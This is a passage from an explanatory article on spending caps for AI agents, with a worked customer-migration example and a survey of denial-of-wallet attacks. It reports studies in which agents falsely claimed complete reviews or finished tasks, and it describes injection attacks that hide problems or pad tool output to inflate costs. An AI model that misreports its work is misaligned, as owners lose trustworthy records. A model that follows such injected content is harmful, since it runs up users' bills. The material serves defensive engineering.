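- **The model rushes near a limit.** If its owner can save the work and continue in a fresh context, the model may do better without a countdown.
- **The agent is negotiating.** An agent that knows it can pay up to $900 for a flight could reveal this to the seller. The payment system can enforce the maximum without telling the agent.

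The owner can test whether a budget message helps a particular agent by running the same tasks under the same cap with the message, with an unrelated message of the same length, and with neither. The test needs many runs. Even with 544 runs per version, Nabi and colleagues could measure the difference only to within about 3.5 percentage points, so a trial of 20 runs would detect only a very large effect.

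## What happens when an agent reaches its cap mid-task

Even an agent that knows its budget will sometimes reach the cap before it finishes its task. The program running it can then stop the agent immediately, let it tidy up first, or pause it until someone decides what to do.

A hypothetical agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old system to a new one, in batches of 100. For each batch, it copies the records, checks the copies and deletes the originals, which costs 50 cents. Preparation costs another 75 cents, so the whole job would cost $50.75, but the owner has capped the run at $32.

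### What a sudden stop leaves behind

The agent finishes 62 batches, or 6,200 records, and copies the 63rd. That brings its spending to $32, and the program kills it before it can delete that batch's originals. The company now has 6,200 customers in the new system, 3,700 in the old one and 100 in both. Staff have to search two systems, and when one of those 100 customers moves, they may update the address in only one of the two records.

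The agent's notes on its progress disappear too if the program kept them only in memory. A new run with the same instruction would find 3,800 records in the old system. If it copied them all without checking, 100 customers would end up with two accounts.

A more cautious agent might keep every original until the end. That protects the data but makes a restart worse, because all 10,000 originals would still be there and the next run could start again from the first. If it did, it would hit the same cap at about the same place. A nightly job like this could cost $32 a night and never reach the last customers.

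Agents often repeat finished work. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 13,988 runs in simulated apps. In 1,897 cases, an error stopped an agent's code after it had attempted at least one change, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and attempted the same changes again. Where some changes had demonstrably gone through, an estimated quarter of the recoveries did lasting harm, mostly by duplicating something. Most of these agents used older or smaller models, and none of the stops came from a cap. But the agents could still see their own history, which an agent starting a fresh run can't.

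If the new system identifies customers by their old customer number, copying a customer twice updates one record instead of creating two. The model shouldn't invent the identifier, because it may not reuse it. In a pilot of 17 cases by Trofimov and Novikov, a model often gave a repeated operation a new idempotency key, the identifier a system uses to recognize repeats.

Saving progress after every batch also helps. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends regular checkpoints (saved copies of a run's state) and steps that are safe to repeat. But *ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent did in other systems. If the last checkpoint came after batch 60, the restored agent would look for the originals from batches 61 and 62, which it had already deleted. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 agent frameworks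 and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

A resumed run should therefore compare its checkpoint with both systems before it changes anything. The test system in *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) accepts earlier work only as an unbroken, verified sequence, which here means batches 1 to 62. The data may also have changed during the break. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that web agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions after a user interrupted them with new instructions. If the migration stops on Friday and resumes on Monday, the agent should copy batch 63 again before deleting the originals, in case a customer's address changed over the weekend.

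### Choosing a response

| Response | What happens to the migration | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | 100 customers remain in both systems | A suspected runaway |
| Orderly wind-down | The agent finishes its batch and records where it stopped | Most other runs |
| Pause for approval | Everything waits for a decision | A nearly finished task |
| Cheaper model | A less expensive model moves the remaining records | Routine work, if the switch comes early enough |
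| Partial delivery | The company starts using the records that have moved | Work whose parts are useful separately |

The program should stop a suspected runaway agent immediately instead of letting it wind down, because winding down would give a faulty agent more time to act. If the agent has been deleting originals without checking the copies, finishing its batch could destroy another 100 records. The program should also keep the logs and files for inspection.

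Stopping a nearly finished task can cost more than finishing it. After 9,700 records, the last three batches would cost $1.50. If someone who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes approving them, the approval costs $5, so a small automatic extension would be cheaper. A pause also costs money if the agent is renting a server. At 50 cents an hour, waiting from 6 pm on Friday to 8 am on Monday costs $31, almost as much as the whole run.

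A **task that must not be left half done** needs enough money set aside, before it starts, to finish or undo it. The agent could also copy the customer records into a staging area and switch the company over only when all 10,000 are there. If it stopped at 6,200, the old system would still be complete and in use. Trofimov and Novikov suggest a similar approach for code written by agents, holding back all of a block's changes until the whole block succeeds, but they didn't test it.

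If the agent is going to finish the task on a cheaper model, it has to switch well before it reaches the cap. If the cheaper model could move a batch for 10 cents, the agent would have to switch no later than the end of batch 53 to finish within $32. Switching after batch 62 would leave 25 cents for the remaining 38 batches, which would cost $3.80 in total. The cheaper model may also make more mistakes with unusual records, so it needs the same checks.

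Partial delivery works best when the job has natural stages. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing work so that each completed stage is useful on its own. If the agent moved one office's customers at a time, a stop would leave most offices with all their customers in one system. For research, the program can ask for an answer before the budget runs out. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, if the agent has no answer when its remaining tokens fall below a threshold, the program stops the search and prompts it to answer from the evidence it already has.

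### The wind-down and its reserve

An orderly wind-down starts at a soft limit, set at the cap minus a reserve. Once spending reaches the soft limit, the program and the agent take these steps:

1. **Block new work.** The program refuses new batches and new subagents, and cancels any that are still waiting to start.
2. **Finish or undo the current unit.** The agent deletes the originals of the batch it has copied, or removes the copies.
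3. **Save the state.** The program records the last completed batch and any records that need attention.
4. **Release resources.** It shuts down rented machines, unlocks records and cancels scheduled jobs.
5. **Report.** The owner gets a list of what is done, undone and uncertain.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents' safety, requires a similar sequence after a stop signal, except that the agent must stop making changes immediately and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the signal but keeps working fails the test. The stricter rule makes sense when a person says "stop", because they may have seen something going wrong. Reaching a budget limit usually doesn't indicate a problem, so finishing one batch is reasonable.

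The reserve should come from the measured cost of each step in trial wind-downs, using a high figure such as the 95th percentile:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finish a slow batch | $0.80 |
| Save the state | $0.10 |
| Release resources | $0.05 |
| Write the report | $0.10 |
| **Reserve** | **$1.05** |

With a cap of $32, the soft limit is $30.95. The agent has spent $30.75 after batch 60, so it starts batch 61 and passes the soft limit partway through. It finishes that batch at $31.25 and completes the wind-down at no more than $31.50. It has moved 6,100 records and left none in both systems. The sudden stop moved 6,200 records, one batch more, but left 100 in both systems.

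Agents working in parallel need a larger reserve. Five subagents could each be in the middle of a slow batch, which would raise the reserve to $4.25. The trials should also take place late in long runs, because each step costs more as the history grows.

Ordinary code can save the state, shut down machines and count records at almost no cost, and it still works if the agent ignores instructions. The agent only needs to deal with the current batch and explain anything unusual. Anthropic's task budgets are meant to help a model finish gracefully, but Claude Code doesn't support them, so developers using it need another way to start the wind-down. Some models also rush when a limit seems near, which is a reason not to mention the wind-down to the agent until it begins.

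The hard limit stays at $32 to stop an agent that doesn't comply. The wind-down also needs a time limit, because an agent waiting on a stuck command spends almost nothing and might never reach the hard limit.

### What current products do at the limit

| Product | What happens at the limit | Can the work continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted agents | The session pauses with the reason `budget_reached` | Yes, as soon as someone raises the cap |
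| Anthropic's Agent SDK (software for building agents) | An error such as `error_max_budget_usd` | Yes, using the session's ID |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | A `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, or a message the developer has written | If the developer has saved the state |
| Docker Agent | A message that names the limit | Only after someone edits the settings |
| LangChain's tool-call limit | By default, further calls fail and the agent carries on | The run hasn't stopped |
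| LangChain's model-call limit | By default, the run ends | In a new run, unless the whole conversation has reached its limit |

Anthropic's hosted agents are the most convenient to pause and resume. In a demonstration, Avilla gave a research agent a cap of 10 cents. It stopped at 12 cents, because the platform lets the request that crosses the cap finish. The agent had made 11 tool calls and hadn't written any of its report. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, it continued from where it had stopped and finished at a total of $1.83. However, a developer has to set the cap when creating the session and can't restore one after removing it.

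The Agent SDK returns no result text when a run hits a limit, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. A program that shows users only the result text would therefore show them nothing. It has to check the error type to tell them why the run stopped.

OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a sample message for developers to use: "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A user who reads it learns that the work is incomplete, but not what the agent has already changed. If the agent stopped partway through a migration, a user who narrowed the request could start a second run on top of the first one's changes. Without such a message, the program raises an error, and the developer who posted *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* couldn't retrieve the work done before it. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes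 the same problem with the step limit in LangGraph, a LangChain product. Both are individual forum posts, but they're a good reason to save progress outside the framework.

Docker's message is the clearest because it names the setting that stopped the run, the amount used and the amount allowed. But Docker's *Budget* explains that a budget stop doesn't change whether a test run counts as passed, so someone who reads only the pass marks could miss the stop. Docker keeps the spending counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them even if the agent resumes an old conversation. An automatic restart could therefore give the agent a second full budget.

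It is easiest to overlook that an agent has reached a limit in LangChain, because the agent can still write its final answer without the tool it needed. Developers can choose to end the run or raise an error instead. For limits on model calls, ending the run is the default, according to LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*.

It may be unsafe to resume a run when the cost of one of its requests is unknown. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) provides sample code that permanently blocks a run if it can't confirm what a request cost. Further work then needs a new run with its own budget.

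### Unfinished work that looks finished

Agents often present incomplete work as complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents using 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the models' context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it falsely claimed a full review in its report or didn't disclose that it had skipped files.

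Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but agents failed to disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, so the rates are probably lower in easier work.

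Reports from everyday work are also unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when users challenged them, the most common type overstated how complete the work was. One agent reported "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place. Another reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10.

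Neither study tested agents that were wrapping up their work at a cap. A wrong report could do more harm in that situation because the next run may rely on it. If the agent reports 65 completed batches when it has finished only 61, the next run could skip 400 customers, and the company might then shut down the old system with their records still in it.

Code should therefore do the counting, by comparing customer numbers in the two systems. Its report would read "6,200 moved, 3,700 not moved, 100 uncertain" after the sudden stop, and "6,100 moved, 3,900 not moved, 0 uncertain" after the wind-down. Either report should also name the cap that stopped the run.

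Asking another model to read the agent's closing message isn't a good substitute. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models acting as judges tend to take confident wording as evidence of success. A detector that compares claims with the run's records does better. Yang and colleagues built one that caught 87% of unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to look for them. About one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false.

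### Extending the budget

Only someone responsible for the money, or a rule they have set in advance, should be able to extend a budget. The agent can ask for more, but neither it nor a parent agent should approve the request. For Anthropic's hosted agents, a supervising program can receive a notice when a session hits its cap and decide whether to raise the cap. If the program approves every increase, the cap doesn't limit spending, as with the prepaid wallet that kept refilling itself.

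Qoder, which makes a coding agent, advises checking for loops and blocked tools before raising a step limit. An approver therefore needs to see recent progress as well as the total. An agent that moved 2,000 records with its last $10 is working normally, but if it moved only 200, more money probably won't help.

The approver also needs a cost estimate from the program's records, because models tend to underestimate costs. After the wind-down, the remaining 39 batches would cost $19.50. Preparing again would add 75 cents and a new reserve would add $1.05, for a total of $21.30, so the cap would have to rise from $32 to about $53. The request should also explain what happens if the approver refuses, such as staff having to search two systems.

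The $31.50 already spent is no reason to continue, because it is gone either way. The approver should compare the cost of finishing with the value of finishing. If a person could move the last 3,900 records with an import tool for $10, the agent should stop. But if finishing is worth $45 and there is no cheaper way, spending another $21.30 makes sense, even though the total of about $53 is more than the job is worth.

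This reasoning can fail when the estimates are wrong. An agent could ask for $10 five times, each time expecting to finish. Each request would look worthwhile on its own, since $10 is much less than $45, but the owner would spend $50 on extensions and might still have an unfinished migration. Each missed estimate is also a reason to trust the next one less.

An outer ceiling, set before the run starts, limits this loss. The owner might allow two extensions and a total of $65, counting every restart of the task. When the agent reaches that ceiling, it stops, and someone decides whether to finish the job another way. An automatic extension for nearly finished work should count toward the same ceiling and be available only once. Otherwise, an agent that is always three batches from the end could keep getting another $1.50.

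## Attacks that run up an agent's costs

Runaway bills can also be deliberate. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone harms a victim by running up the victim's usage bill.

*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the threat for serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs small pieces of code on demand and charges for each use. An older attack, denial of service, floods a system with requests until it stops working. A serverless system adds capacity to meet the flood, so it keeps working while the owner's bill grows. Kelly and colleagues argue that a denial-of-wallet attack could get past defences built for denial of service.

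The attack takes far fewer requests against a language model, because a single request can cost so much. Ten large calls to Claude Fable 5.2, at up to 50 cents each, can cost $5, which is what Amazon S3 used to charge for a million refused requests.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, used to cover only denial of service against models. Its 2025 list expanded this into "unbounded consumption", as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the problem as an application letting people use a model excessively and without control. The category includes financial losses and copying a model by collecting its answers, as well as outages and slow service.

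OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and that the entry now covers stolen credentials and focuses on how little an attacker must spend to run up a large bill. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, so the entry also calls for limits on tokens and spending, and for circuit breakers on agents. A vote by practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, so the rise mostly reflects growing concern and doesn't measure how common these attacks are.

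### How an attacker makes an agent expensive

| Method | What the attacker needs | Why it is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a public agent with requests | Access to the agent, often through free accounts | One message can start a run with many paid steps |
| Provoking long reasoning | Control of some text the agent reads, such as a web page | Providers bill reasoning as output, which costs more per token than input |
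| Prolonging a run | Control of a tool or page the agent uses | Each extra step resends a growing history |
| Stealing an API key | The key | The thief can spend as fast as the provider's rate limits allow |

Flooding an agent with requests takes the least skill. If a customer-service agent costs its owner 20 cents a conversation, a script that opens 10,000 conversations costs the owner $2,000.

An attacker who provokes long reasoning or prolongs a run doesn't need an account with the victim, because legitimate users trigger the attack when their agents read a page or call a tool that contains it. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry called *Agentic Resource Consumption*, which covers pushing an agent into making unnecessary tool calls or delegating work to itself in a loop. The user may still get the right answer and notice nothing. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) counts an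 attack as successful even if the agent completes its task, because the extra cost is itself the harm.

A hostile tool can greatly increase an agent's costs just by returning too much text, because the agent rereads each result at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such tools in *Persistent Billable State*. At list prices, the most expensive session under attack cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents.

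Suppose an agent has a 4,000-token prompt and makes 20 calls. If each tool result is 500 tokens, the agent reads 175,000 tokens in total, which costs $1.40 at Claude Fable 5.2's price without caching. If a hostile tool pads each result to 10,000 tokens, the total is 1.98 million tokens and the cost is $15.84.

### How much the attacks add

Attacks that run up computing costs predate chatbots. In 2020 researchers described "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Later attacks are also designed to keep the answer correct so that nobody notices.

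*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid unrelated problems in the text that models read to answer questions. The models worked on the hidden problems, then answered the user's question as usual. In later tests, Kumar and colleagues hid problems in the files that coding agents read.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested six models in a simulator with a tool that made them take long, unnecessary steps before it returned the correct result. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) tried a similar attack on a full installation of the open-source agent OpenClaw with commercial models. It delivered the attack through a skill, an add-on that contains instructions and code.

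| Attack and model | Normal use | Under attack | Increase | Did the answers stay correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem, o1, reading questions | 160 reasoning tokens | 7,440 | 46× | Yes (100% both times) |
| Hidden problem, GPT-5, reading questions | 150 reasoning tokens | 2,940 | 20× | Almost always (100%, then 99%) |
| Hidden problem, OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 reasoning tokens | 9,175 | 12.7× | Yes (all tests passed) |
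| Hidden problem, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 reasoning tokens | 622 | 2.8× | Yes (all tests passed) |
| Hostile tool, Mistral Large, simulator | 87 output tokens | 57,255 | 658× | Mostly (84%, then at least 78%) |
| Hostile skill, OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents | 15× | Yes |
| Hostile skill, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.7 cents | $1.01 | 5.4× | No |

The largest multiples come from requests that normally cost very little. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 87 output tokens cost about a third of a cent and 57,255 cost $2.29. One request at that price isn't ruinous, but the loss is serious for a service with thousands of users.

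The 658-fold increase also comes from a simulator. OpenClaw could write scripts to produce the text that the skill demanded, so Gemini's output stayed below 1,300 tokens and most of the extra cost came from rereading the history. Ordinary OpenClaw requests were already expensive because each read between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. Dong and colleagues compared the attack with typical requests rather than with the same task done normally, so the multiples they report are approximate.

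Counting only reasoning tokens can understate the cost of an attack. Kumar and colleagues found that coding agents wrote extra files to solve the hidden problems. Claude Code's reasoning grew only 2.8 times, but its output grew about four times, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500.

Newer models were no more resistant. On one set of factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used 1,710. Some of the difference between the Claude models may be because newer models reason for longer anyway.

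Screening the text didn't work well either. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrails (programs that check text for attacks), and none flagged the hidden problems. Having another model paraphrase the text brought reasoning down to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy fell from 60% to 50% or less. A filter meant to keep only relevant text either removed useful information along with the hidden problem or left the problem in and removed the rest.

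### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an API key can use the models directly, bypassing any limits inside the victim's agent or gateway. In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described attackers who had stolen cloud credentials through a flaw in an outdated web program. They planned to sell access to Anthropic's Claude models and leave the account's owner to pay. Sysdig called this "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

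Nobody is known to have lost that amount in the case Sysdig described. It is a worst case, in which the thief uses up the account's quota in many regions at once (GBHackers, 2024), so blocking unused regions would lower it considerably. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September attackers were also trying to switch on models the victim had never enabled, and the potential cost had passed $100,000 a day. Some buyers had been banned by model providers or lived in countries under sanctions.

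Victims have reported actual bills in 2026, mostly in forum posts. In February, someone used a stolen Google API key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges in 48 hours. The victim, a company of three developers in Mexico, normally spent $180 a month and said the bill would bankrupt it (Tom's Hardware, *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*). The company says Google offered no reduction (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). Google's support staff reportedly cited the "shared responsibility model", under which customers have to protect their own keys (VPNCentral, *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*).

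The thief spent about $1,700 an hour on average. The following month, Google added project spending caps, which take effect about ten minutes after spending reaches the limit. At the thief's average rate, a $200 cap with that delay would have limited the bill to about $490.

Some of the other victims had never treated their keys as secret. Developers have long put Google keys in public web pages and apps to identify a project to services such as Google Maps. If a key has no restrictions and someone enables Gemini in the same project, the old key works for Gemini too. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported*, a developer traced the charges to a key that Google's Firebase service had created automatically for an Android app. Researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026).

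Two forum posts describe large bills from old Maps keys:

- A family tyre shop in Brazil usually paid $44 a month. In June 2026 Google charged its card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The owner had created the key in 2021 and later enabled Gemini to build a small internal app (*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*).
- Another organisation received a bill of about $19,000 through a key from 2018. Its case had been open with Google's billing support for over two months (*Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*).

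Google began enforcing spending caps on Gemini accounts in April, two months before the tyre shop's bill. Either the shop's cap was far above its normal spending or the cap failed to stop the charges. A cap that suits large customers gives little protection to a shop that spends $44 a month, so small customers should set their own lower caps.

### What each defence misses

**Authentication** stops floods of anonymous requests and lets the operator set a budget for each user. It doesn't stop a hostile tool from running up costs, because the agents that call the tool belong to users who have logged in properly. It also doesn't stop a thief who has the provider key, because the thief can call the provider directly without logging in to the operator's service.

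Per-user budgets limit what one account can spend, but an attacker can open more accounts. When a hostile tool causes the spending, it uses up the victim's budget rather than the attacker's.

**Limits on a whole run** are necessary because limits on each call give little protection. Zhou and colleagues capped each model response at 16,384 tokens, yet attacked runs averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens, depending on the model and test set. tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) recommends checking budgets before each tool call and each new subagent, and aborting any run that exceeds one. If the program only logs a warning, the attack can continue.

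A run limit caps the loss from the attack but doesn't prevent it. When Zhou and colleagues limited the tokens and tool calls in each session, the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. If a task normally costs 10 cents and its cap is $5, an attacker can multiply the cost by 50, so simple tasks need much lower caps than difficult ones.

Very low caps stop legitimate work too. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent completed 13 of 24 tasks under a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 22 when the program released more money only as the agent made progress. A higher fixed cap might also have helped, but it would have given an attacker more to spend. Releasing money in stages is safe only if the program has evidence of progress that a hostile tool can't fake, such as a passing test.

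The program can also shorten tool results before adding them to the history. Deleting old results would save more, but the agent often needs them. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents using models from two providers succeeded in 10 and 11 of 12 cases when the history was compressed, but in only 2 of 12 when it was deleted. Few developers seem to have added protections of this kind. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories of tool servers and related software and found visible safeguards in only 71.

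**Anomaly detection** works only if it measures the right thing. Zhou and colleagues tested monitors that judge whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious or unsafe, and these flagged the hostile tool in fewer than 3% of cases. A simple comparison with normal token use would have caught a jump from 87 tokens to 57,255. But it could easily miss the attack on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which raised the cost of a request to less than three times the usual amount, because legitimate tasks vary more than that. Attackers can also start with small results and gradually make them larger to stay below an alarm threshold.

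**Restricted keys** would have prevented the bills from old Maps keys, because a key that works only for Maps can't call Gemini. A thief who steals a key restricted to Gemini can still use it to call Gemini, so that key also needs its own spending cap and should never appear in a web page or app, where anyone can copy it.

### How a cap can turn an attack into an outage

A hard cap limits the bill, but an attacker can use it to shut the service down. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that would cause uncontrolled spending if there were no budget interrupts legitimate work when there is one.

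Suppose a company runs a public agent with a shared cap of $500 a day, of which its 200 customers normally use $100. An attacker finds a way to make each run cost $2. Just after the cap resets at midnight, the attacker begins keeping 50 runs going at once, each lasting ten minutes. This exhausts the cap in 50 minutes, and nobody else can use the agent until the next midnight. If the attacker repeats this every day for a month, the company pays $15,000 for a service its customers can hardly use.

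The company then limits each user to $5 a day, while keeping the shared cap. The table shows what happens if the attacker spends as much as possible before any customers arrive.

| Attacker's accounts | Shared cap only | With $5 per-user caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 lost, everyone locked out | $5 lost, normal service |
| 50 | $500 lost, everyone locked out | $250 lost, normal service |
| 80 | $500 lost, everyone locked out | $400 lost, just enough left for customers |
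| 100 | $500 lost, everyone locked out | $500 lost, everyone locked out |

The per-user cap stops an attacker with one account, but an attacker with 100 accounts can still cause a complete outage. Opening 100 accounts may take only a few minutes if each one needs just an email address. The company could raise the shared cap to $1,000, but the attacker would need only 200 accounts to reach it and could cost the company twice as much. Lowering the per-user cap to $1 instead would force the attacker to open 500 accounts, but it would also block legitimate customers who spend $3 a day.

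A better solution is to divide the $500. If new accounts share $100 a day and established customers share $400, the attacker's 100 new accounts can use up only the $100. Other new users are locked out for the rest of that day, but established customers are unaffected. An attacker could open accounts months in advance, so age alone shouldn't make an account count as established. The company might also require a verified payment, for example. Making users prepay for what they use would shift the cost of the attack from the company to the attacker.

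The company could also guarantee every customer a share, which would be $2.50 each with 200 customers, so that no customer could use up another's allowance. But most of the money would sit unused on a normal day, and anyone who needed more than $2.50 would have to wait.

The per-user caps would make the attack easier to spot. If two or three accounts normally reach $5 in a day and 100 reach it before 1 am, the company can suspend new accounts before its customers wake up, though this requires an automatic response or someone on call.

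A hostile tool can cause the same outage without fake accounts. If 100 real customers use the tool and it adds $5 to each customer's costs, the shared cap is used up. Limiting each run to 50 cents would reduce the loss to $50 if each customer tried once. The company should also track spending by tool, so that it can block the hostile one without cutting off the customers who used it.

Whether an outage is better than a large bill depends on the service. The three developers in Mexico would presumably have preferred two days without Gemini to a bill for $82,314. A company that earns $20,000 a day through its agent would lose far more from a day's outage than from the $500 the attacker used up. Such a company could let an employee raise the cap after checking where the money is going. OWASP also recommends keeping part of a service running under heavy load. For example, the agent could switch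 to a cheaper model once spending reached $400, so the remaining $100 would last longer.

A thief with a stolen key can similarly stop a company's own agent by using up the account's spending cap or rate limit at the provider, as Plushcap's *LLMjacking* notes. Putting each service in its own project, with its own key and cap, would limit the financial loss to one project. But if the projects share an account-wide rate limit, the thief could still slow them all down until someone revoked the key.
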